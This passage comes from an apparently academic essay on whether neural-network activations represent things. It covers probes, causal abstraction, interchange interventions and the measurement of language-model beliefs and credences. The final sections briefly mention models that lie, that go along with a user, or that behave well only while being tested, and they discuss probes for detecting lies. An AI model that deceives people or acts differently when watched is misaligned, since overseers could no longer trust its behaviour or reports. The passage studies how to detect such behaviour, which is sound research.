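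Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. BERT may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would change the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

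All of these interventions have to leave other properties unchanged, which is difficult. A popular method of erasing a property is iterative null-space projection. Researchers train a linear probe, remove the part of the activation that it uses, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.

Suppose an activation is (3, 1). One probe reads the part of speech from the first number, and another reads whether the word is plural from the sum of the two. Erasing the part of speech changes the activation to (0, 1), so the second probe's reading falls from 4 to 1. If the output gets worse, we can't tell which loss was responsible. Harding objects that nothing in the method prevents this. The method also erases more than it needs to, since her test requires only that probes become less certain. She suggests making smaller changes and penalising any that disturb the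 probes for other properties.

Smaller changes don't help if two properties always occur together. Researchers can look for unusual inputs that have one property without the other, but Harding accepts that if they can't change one while holding the other fixed, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

### What the tests show about the alarm

The alarm's unit passes the test for information, since we can read temperature, voltage and danger from it. It also passes the test for use, since forcing its activation to 0.8 makes the alarm sound even when the engine is cold.

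Changing the activation to 0.8 changes every probe's reading. The temperature probe now reads 100 degrees, the voltage probe reads 5 volts, and the danger probe reads "danger". To show that the alarm uses temperature rather than voltage, we would have to change the temperature reading without changing the voltage reading. That is impossible here because both probes calculate their readings from this one activation.

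The test for misrepresentation does better. In the short-circuit example, the activation is 0.75 with the engine at 60 degrees. If the unit represents temperature, the correct activation is 0.4, and setting it to 0.4 silences the alarm. If the unit represents voltage, 0.75 is already correct. The result of the test therefore depends on whether silencing the alarm improves the output. It does if the alarm's task is to sound when the engine is above 90 degrees, but not if its task is to sound when the wire carries more than 4.5 volts.

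Harding's framework takes the task as given, so we have to determine the alarm's task from its design, training or use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general. It also omits the misrepresentation condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. That may be fair if we only want to know whether a state represents something. But to find out what the unit represents, we need both the task and the possibility of error, because the other two conditions can't distinguish temperature from voltage.

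### Matching a network to an algorithm

Each of Harding's tests covers one property at a time, whereas causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about how several parts of a network work together. Researchers write a simple algorithm, propose which parts of the network correspond to its variables, and check whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

Here is a small network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on. Each input, $x_1$ or $x_2$, is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off. The hidden units and the output are

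$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2,$$

and the network's answer is "yes" if $y$ is above 0.5.

| Switches on | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

One hypothesis is that the network computes whether at least one switch is on and whether both are on, then outputs "yes" if the first is true and the second is false. We also need an alignment map, which pairs the variables in this algorithm with parts of the network. Here, the map treats "at least one is on" as true when $h_1$ is above 0.5, and "both are on" as true when $h_2$ is above 0.5.

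We can test the hypothesis with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's activations from one run into another. Suppose we run the network with one switch on, but replace $h_1$ with its value from a run with both on. Then $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is still 0, so $y$ is 2 and the answer is "yes". The algorithm gives the same answer, because "at least one is on" is still true and "both are on" is still false. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For this hypothesis it is 100%.

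A rival hypothesis is that $h_1$ already represents "exactly one is on" and the rest of the network only passes the answer along. This fits every ordinary run, because $h_1$ is 1 exactly when the answer is "yes". But in the swap we just made, $h_1$ came from a run with both switches on, so the rival hypothesis wrongly predicts "no". If we copy $h_1$ from a run on each of the four possible inputs into a run on each of the four, the rival hypothesis is right in 11 of the 16 cases. So an intervention can rule out a reading that is accurate on every ordinary run.

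Variables in trained networks rarely correspond neatly to single units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and computes whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the results. In earlier work, Geiger and others couldn't find the algorithm's variables in any group of units, but found them after rotating a layer's activations.

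### Content from causal role

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to explain why an internal state has its content. Suppose a child does the same task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and follows the obvious algorithm. One variable in the algorithm is true when the two faces have the same expression. Its value depends on states that represent the faces, and it affects a state that represents the child's answer. According to Geiger and colleagues, this role gives the variable its content, and whatever part of the child's brain plays the role has the same content.

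The account satisfies Harding's conditions. The variable carries information about whether the expressions match, and the child uses it to answer. The variable can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling and we force it to "different", the child will give the wrong answer, provided the check on the shapes was correct.

This explains well how the states in the middle of a system get their content, but it works only if the inputs and outputs already have theirs. Geiger and colleagues explicitly set that problem aside. For the alarm, it is the whole problem, because "sound if the engine is above 90 degrees" and "sound if the wire carries more than 4.5 volts" both match the unit perfectly on a working car, and the choice between them depends on what the input represents.

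The disjunction problem also arises here. Suppose the network treats one pair of different faces as the same. We can say that it follows the simple algorithm and has misrepresented that pair, or that it follows a more complicated algorithm with an exception for that pair and has made no mistake. The complicated algorithm fits better, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might still prefer the simple one, because it may be more useful for predicting what the network does next or because the larger system may treat the odd response as an error and correct it.

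### When every algorithm fits

The alignment map for the switches was very simple, but the definition of causal abstraction allows maps of any complexity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same answers if the maps are unrestricted. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that the activations in each layer can lead to every possible output.

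The switch network shows why the first assumption matters. Another algorithm for the same task checks whether only the first switch is on, checks whether only the second is on, and answers "yes" if either is true. No map can recover the results of these two checks from the hidden layer, because $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0 whichever one of the two switches is on.

Large networks rarely lose information like this. If each input has its own activation, a map can work like a lookup table that identifies the input from the activation and gives whatever value the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map only has to return an activation from which the remaining layers produce the answer the algorithm predicts, and the second assumption guarantees that one exists. This is a version of Newman's objection in which the map, rather than the relation, is freely chosen.

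Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. In one task, a language model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Using complex maps, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models whose weights were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the maps must have supplied that ability. On the task with two pairs of objects, complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on random networks. Complex maps also removed differences between layers that had seemed informative with linear maps.

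More encouragingly, Sutter and colleagues also found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. The complexity of the map is therefore evidence about the network, even when the accuracy isn't. But they know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

Simple maps don't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to do the same job as the switch network. It was small enough for them to check every possibility. They searched in two directions:

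| Starting point | What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Parts that give the right answers without the rest | Many such parts, each with several valid interpretations |
| An algorithm | Groups of units that match its variables under every swap | Perfect matches for both algorithms they tried, each in several places |

So even in a network with six hidden units, perfect scores on the standard tests left both the algorithm and its location open.

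### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply to Sutter's theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't hold for linear maps. Another reason for the restriction is that the next layer could easily use the information a linear map finds, since each unit in that layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs.

But restricting the search to linear maps relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, which isn't always true. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the sequence, which a linear map would miss. They knew of no similar case in a large language model after ordinary training, so linear maps seem a sensible default for those models.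 But failing to find a variable with linear maps is only weak evidence that it is absent.

### Demanding that the match generalise

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on whether a match holds for new inputs. If a child who succeeds with shapes and faces uses the algorithm for comparing pairs, the child should also succeed with up and down arrows, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, we should conclude that the variable represents sameness only within some narrower range.

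Researchers have located the variables a language model uses to decide whether a price lies between two numbers. Huang and colleagues found that locating variables this way, using only linear maps, helped them predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

This requirement counts heavily against lookup tables, which have no entries for new inputs. It helps less in choosing between two simple contents. Suppose we use cars with short circuits to test our two algorithms for the alarm. The voltage algorithm predicts every alarm, while the temperature algorithm misses the false ones. If we prefer the algorithm that best predicts the network's behavior, we will choose the voltage one.

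The same will happen whenever a network makes systematic mistakes, because an algorithm that includes the mistakes predicts the network's behaviour better than one that leaves them out. Requiring accurate prediction therefore favours contents on which the network is rarely wrong. Preferring simple algorithms will sometimes correct for this, but it doesn't help with the alarm, because voltage is no more complicated than temperature, so we still need to know what the alarm is supposed to do.

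### Accepting several decompositions

One reply that Méloux and colleagues consider is to stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that lets us predict or control the network. The switch network shows that this can be harmless. We matched $h_1$ and $h_2$ to two separate variables, but we could also say that the hidden layer as a whole represents whether exactly one switch is on. Copying the whole layer from one run into another always copies the answer too, so this description also scores 100%. The second description is just a less detailed version of the first, so we don't have to choose between them, although Méloux and colleagues would count them as incompatible because they involve different algorithms.

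Sparse autoencoders raise a similar issue. Researchers choose an autoencoder's settings, such as how many features it can learn, and these can change how finely it divides the same activations. One autoencoder might find a single feature for dogs where another finds separate features for poodles and terriers, a phenomenon known as feature splitting. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers lack a principled way to decide which division is right, and they question the assumption that one of them must be. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating only one of these levels as real. On this view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and change a network, and the best one may depend on our goal.

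Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite view: a network contains its own explanation, the computations it has learned, and researchers should try to extract it. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the real ones. This rules out explanations that get only the final answer right. But comparing an algorithm's variables with activations requires a map, and Sutter's theorem shows that the result depends heavily on which maps we allow. Their definition therefore needs a restriction on maps before it can identify a single explanation.

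I think Williams and colleagues are right about feature splitting when the finer features just subdivide the coarser one. A poodle feature and a dog feature can both be correct, and if both are active for a picture of a cat, both are wrong. But other decompositions differ on what counts as a mistake. If one has a feature for "horse" and another has a feature for "horse or cow at night", a network that responds to a cow at night as it does to a horse has made an error under the first but not the second. Accepting both decompositions because each is useful for something doesn't settle whether the network made an error.

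### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without specifying the algorithm either one uses. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task, then check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if a network is closer to its own variant only half of the time, which means the two networks are indistinguishable, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variant.

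They tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four based on sorting the list and two based on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell them apart by their answers alone. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms.

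Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task with John and Mary. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve it differently. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If these results hold up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works the same way.

Like Regnault's comparisons of thermometers, the method can show that two networks differ even when nobody knows what either represents. But showing that two networks work the same way doesn't establish what they represent. Two copies of the engine alarm would match perfectly, and the match wouldn't help us tell whether they represent temperature or voltage.

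### Matching the claim to the evidence

If the test results fit several interpretations, researchers should say so. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. For example, researchers might claim that a layer of a language model represents refusal, meaning that it controls whether the model declines a request. A successful probe shows that they can predict refusals from that layer. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses shows that the layer affects refusals in the conditions they tested. Neither result shows that this is the only mechanism controlling refusals, or that it will work the same way against new methods of tricking the model.

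They recommend stating the equivalence class of a claim, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart. The class depends on what researchers can do. A magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, if a text's topic changes every time its sentiment does, no analysis of those texts can separate the two.

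A researcher who has studied the alarm only in working cars should therefore report only that its unit represents temperature, voltage, danger or something else that correlates with them. A short circuit plays the same role as the magnet, showing that the unit follows voltage when voltage no longer tracks temperature. Whether the unit is then in error depends on what the alarm is for, which another intervention on the same network won't reveal.

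## Assigning beliefs to language models

To find out whether a language model is lying, a researcher has to know what the model believes, and labelling its features is not enough for that. If features for "earthquake" and "Tokyo" are both active, the model might be representing that an earthquake has hit Tokyo or that none has. The content of a belief is a whole proposition, so the researcher also has to find out how the model combines the concepts.

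The researcher also has to identify the model's attitude toward the content. A model that represents an earthquake in Tokyo may believe it happened, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. The attitude can be hard to identify even in a simple system. In the engine alarm, an activation above 0.7 could be a report that the engine is too hot or an instruction to sound the alarm. The unit has only one effect, so nothing in the network distinguishes these interpretations.

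Attitudes also affect behavior jointly. People who believe it is raining will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. We can therefore test a claim about one attitude only by assuming something about others, and if we are wrong about what a system believes, we may not notice that we are also wrong about what it wants.

### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) defines "propositional interpretability" as explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. His long-term goal is a "thought logging" system that would list a model's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win. A complete log would never end, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France is also disposed to accept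 endlessly many consequences, such as "Paris is in France or pigs can fly". One solution is to log only active judgements, which a network would encode in its activations, and leave out what it only stores in its weights.

Causal tracing is one of four existing methods that Chalmers reviews. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and disrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produces "Paris". They then restore activations one layer at a time to see which ones bring "Paris" back. Meng and colleagues edited a layer they found this way, and the model's output then placed the tower in Rome and included advice to fly there to see it. But when critics gave such a model "Rome has a tower called", it did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences.

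Researchers can use probes to decode propositions as well as concepts. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name belongs with which country. By combining the three, they can decode the proposition that Greg lives in Italy without training a separate probe for it. However, researchers can train such probes only where they already know the facts. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance, but they mostly yield concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with no indication of which beliefs about the bridge to assign to the model.

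The fourth method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. This reasoning is already in whole sentences and can mention goals and probabilities, which the other methods rarely capture. But it often omits or misstates what led to the answer.

Even if these methods worked perfectly, we would need a theory of what makes an attribution true. Chalmers starts from David Lewis's 1974 problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. For an AI system, those facts are its weights, activations, training history and, where they matter, its surroundings. A complete theory of content would let us work out the system's attitudes from these facts. Chalmers expects the theory to combine the information a state carries with how the system uses that state. Information works less well for determining the content of abstract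 concepts like democracy, and use is often compatible with several contents, so any indeterminacy left by the theory would carry over to a thought log.

### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) take a more practical approach. They look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and propose four standards for treating it as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

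| Standard | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where we expect the model to know the answer | a state that has little to do with truth |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when we rephrase a sentence | a state that depends on the wording |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for different subjects | a patchwork of separate codes for cities, numbers and so on |
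| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output | information that is present but idle |

A probe's accuracy is not enough by itself to assign beliefs to a model. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but the sentences they used contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. Friedman and Duede report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that later work found two directions in activation space, where researchers had looked for only one. The first tracks truth across topics, and the reading along the second depends on whether the sentence is negated.

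Coherence is not enough either, because the sentences that are true in a consistent piece of fiction also obey logic. Accuracy rules out the fiction, but not every rival. We can check accuracy only on questions with settled answers, where "true" coincides with "accepted by the scientific community". Uniformity and use don't separate these two contents, since a model could track scientific opinion on every subject and rely on it constantly. We would need cases where the experts are wrong, which we usually can't identify. A partial solution is to use short stories in which the reader knows where a key is and every character is mistaken about it. This separates what is true from what people accept, but only within the story.

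Whether a model uses a representation is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If we change a model's representation of a subject from singular to plural, we expect "are" instead of "is". If we make a model represent "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, the change we should expect in its advice depends on its goal. A model trying to keep the user dry might recommend a newspaper in the rain instead of an umbrella. True beliefs would also help a model trying to get the user wet, but the same intervention might lead that model to recommend an umbrella.

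Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity pragmatic, unlike the other criteria, because a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way that would be of little use to an interpreter. A failure of uniformity may therefore reflect the limits of our methods. But anyone who wants to read a model's beliefs about questions nobody can yet answer must rely on uniformity.

### A number for how strongly a model believes something

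Beliefs also come in degrees, which philosophers call credences. A language model outputs probabilities of words. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes deriving credences from these word probabilities by asking the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and looking at the probability it gives to each possible reply.

The probability of "yes" alone would be too low, because the model might also agree by saying "sure" or "indeed". So we add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing to get $as(p)$, and of all the ways of disagreeing to get $ds(p)$. The model might also decline to answer, which says nothing about how strongly it believes $p$, so we leave out every other reply:

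$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If the model agrees with probability 0.30 and disagrees with probability 0.10, its credence is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The remaining 0.60 is the probability of other replies and doesn't affect the credence.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a number like this measures a belief only if the model's states are supposed to be true. A false belief is defective, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining that you run a restaurant when you don't. By this standard, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, but one also trained to be truthful may have them. They acknowledge that human feedback might tie a model's states only to what the human judges believe, rather than to what is true.

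They also argue that credences in a model trained for truth ought to obey the laws of probability. Suppose the model's credence in $p$ is 0.75 and its credence in "not $p$", when asked separately, is 0.40. These add up to 1.15, but they should add up to 1. We can measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and adding the results. If $p$ is true, the model's credences score 0.25² + 0.40² = 0.2225, while credences of 0.675 and 0.325, which do add up to 1, score 0.2113. If $p$ is false, the scores are 0.9225 and 0.9113. The second pair is more accurate in both cases, which is a reason for a model trained for truth to have those credences instead.

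The formula measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. They say it will not work for a model that can lie, which is the kind of model we most want to check.

### Literal claims that may be false

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that when researchers say a model is 75% confident, they mean it literally, not as shorthand for a fact about word probabilities. Researchers who train models to be honest about their confidence distinguish a model that reports its own uncertainty from one that imitates a careful person, and this distinction makes sense only if the model has some uncertainty to report.

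If the claims are literal, they can be false. Keeling and Street think language models may have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. For example, a probe that predicts whether sentences are true doesn't show that the model has anything like a degree of confidence. Even if models do have credences, the usual methods might not measure them, and then most published claims about them would be wrong.

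They reject a formula of the same form as the one above because it ignores replies like "probably". Two models might both say "yes" with probability 0.30 and "no" with probability 0.10, while one gives most of the remaining probability to "very likely" and the other to "I doubt it". The formula assigns both a credence of 0.75. Counting "very likely" as well would require combining the reply's probability with the confidence it expresses, and there is no obvious rule for that.

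The credence assigned to a model also depends on its temperature, a setting users can control that determines how evenly the model spreads probability over possible words. If there is one word for agreeing and one for disagreeing, a credence of 0.75 at a temperature of 1 becomes 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.63 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the model was trained, normally 1. In this simple case, changing the temperature never reverses which of two claims gets the higher credence, so the ranking of claims is less arbitrary than the exact credences.

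Rewording the question causes more trouble because it can change the credence. Suppose that asking "Is it true that $p$?" leaves the probability of agreeing at 0.30 but raises the probability of disagreeing to 0.20. The credence is now 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The two questions mean the same thing, and there is no better reason to use one than the other.

### What a change of wording can show

The gap between 0.75 and 0.60 might be an error in measuring a stable credence, the questions might measure something else, or the model might have no stable credence about $p$. We can't find out which by repeating the questions, because the model computes the same probabilities from the same prompt every time. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for probabilities that models state in words. Averaging five forecasts of an asset's next-day return made the forecasts only slightly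 more coherent, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Some changes to the prompt did affect coherence.

It is more informative to compare the wordings on many claims. In terms of odds, the credence fell from 3 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, so the new wording halved the odds. Here are two ways the comparison could continue:

| Claim | First wording | Second wording, if it always halves the odds | Second wording, if there is no pattern |
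|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

If the second wording always halves the odds, the two questions are like thermometers with different scales, and we can convert one reading into the other. If there is no pattern, the questions give different results even for which claim the model finds most credible, so at least one of them must measure credence poorly. If we try many more wordings and find no common ranking of the claims, it becomes more likely that there was no credence to measure.

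Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a large test of this kind. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will give the higher result. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking how likely the outcome was and others asking for a decision. They then assumed that the model had a single degree of belief $z$ about each case, and that the probability of deciding "yes" on prompt $j$ was

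$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z),$$

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. Each prompt has its own leaning towards "yes", $\alpha_j$, and its own sensitivity, $\beta_j$. A wording that always halves the odds fits this easily, with $\alpha_j = -0.69$ and $\beta_j = 1$.

The test is informative only if the formula is this simple. Smolin and Wilder point out that one number can encode any behaviour if we can decode it however we like. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms.

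For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some prompts predicted the responses to others well. Given two cases with different responses, the predictions put them in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, and they accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation. Describing each belief with two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Some of these models still seemed to draw on one underlying quantity, but on scales that didn't match across prompts. So weak models may lack a stable credence, but this seems a poor general explanation for strong models, at least on questions like these.

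However, the inferred belief may be specific to a particular conversation. When Smolin and Wilder split a model's reasoning into separate branches, they found that its beliefs changed as it reasoned. Two wordings of a question could therefore give different numbers because they led the model to think about it differently, and both numbers could be right.

We can also check whether a stated probability is the one that guides a model's choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes looking for choices that contain information missing from the stated probability. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of disease but recommends tests for only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the recommendations contained information that the 30% figure left out. Smolin and Wilder applied a similar check to the beliefs they had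 inferred and found that, for capable models, those beliefs left out little information.

These results are good evidence that capable models have something like a stable degree of belief, but weaker evidence about its content. The same number would predict the same decisions whether it tracked if the patient was ill or what a doctor would say about the patient.

### Reading beliefs from the inside

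Researchers can use probes to measure credences without relying on a model's output. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. The probes classified statements about cities, medicines and word meanings as true, false or neither.

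They measured how well a model's support for each belief holds up when other statements are assumed. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also give some support to "Oslo is in Sweden", which makes the belief about Oslo more fragile. For each belief $P$, they probed sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$" for every other statement $x$ that the model didn't reject. The belief's stability is the share of these sentences in which support for $P$ stays above a threshold, so 8 out of 10 gives a stability of 0.8.

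The probabilities from the probes were close to coherent, but rarely exactly coherent. Dies and colleagues then challenged the models in conversation. Among beliefs that the probes had scored as equally probable, the less stable ones changed more on average in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. The internal measure of stability therefore predicted something about behaviour that the probability alone did not. The same statements also tended to be fragile across models, but Dies and colleagues note that this could come from the statements or the shared method rather than the models' own beliefs.

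The probes may still measure something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a sentence is. The same study found that a probe for what people of a given era believed used a direction almost at right angles to the truth direction. This result suggests that a truth probe doesn't simply measure whether somebody would endorse a sentence, but it leaves open whether the model itself believes the sentence.

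### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers are wrong to start looking for beliefs inside the network. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance can guide action, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent, so a state could do well by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and still not be a belief. To tell the two apart, we have to watch the system in many situations and see whether the attitude stays the same when the practical stakes change and whether it responds to evidence.

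Friedman and Duede argue that we should vary a model's prompts, tools and conversation history, and use its behavior to decide what to look for inside it. They support this with a case from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field. Researchers had studied these fish with signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that prey affects only a small part of the field. When they used smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

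Smolin and Wilder's experiment shows how well assigning beliefs to language models can work. They told models to act if the chance of an outcome was above one third, told them that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered them a bet at equivalent odds. These instructions change the stakes, but they shouldn't change a belief. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief predicted decisions across the different descriptions and stakes, as we would expect of belief but not of acceptance that varies with the stakes.

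Herrmann and Levinstein give the best reason for starting with a model's internals. We know other people's beliefs mainly from a lifetime of varied behaviour. We have much less of that from language models, and bets reveal little about a system that can't be paid, but we can record and change everything inside the models. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise find strong evidence that models have internal representations, but leave open whether they have stable dispositions to act. Models now use tools and carry out long tasks, which somewhat weakens the point about limited behaviour but not the point about access to internals.

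Access to a model's internals matters most where its behaviour is ambiguous. Friedman and Duede describe an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, for example on banning single-use plastics, and then had them debate or read about the subject. The models' stated views and choices both shifted, which the researchers could discover without examining the internals. But a model that gives way in a debate may have changed its mind or may just be going along with the other speaker. Similarly, a model that notices it is being tested may behave well only during the test, a problem Friedman and Duede acknowledge.

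Researchers should start with behaviour when calibrating a probe of a model's internal states, but behaviour can't replace the probe. They can use situations where a model has no reason to mislead anyone as fixed points, much as the makers of thermometers used melting ice, and then apply the calibrated probe where the model might lie. In honest conversation, however, what a model believes and what it is about to say are the same, so a probe calibrated only there could be tracking either. Researchers can separate the two by telling a model to lie about facts it clearly knows, and keeping only the probes that still show the truth. They would still have to assume that a model that lies for its own reasons represents the truth in the same way as one that lies on request.
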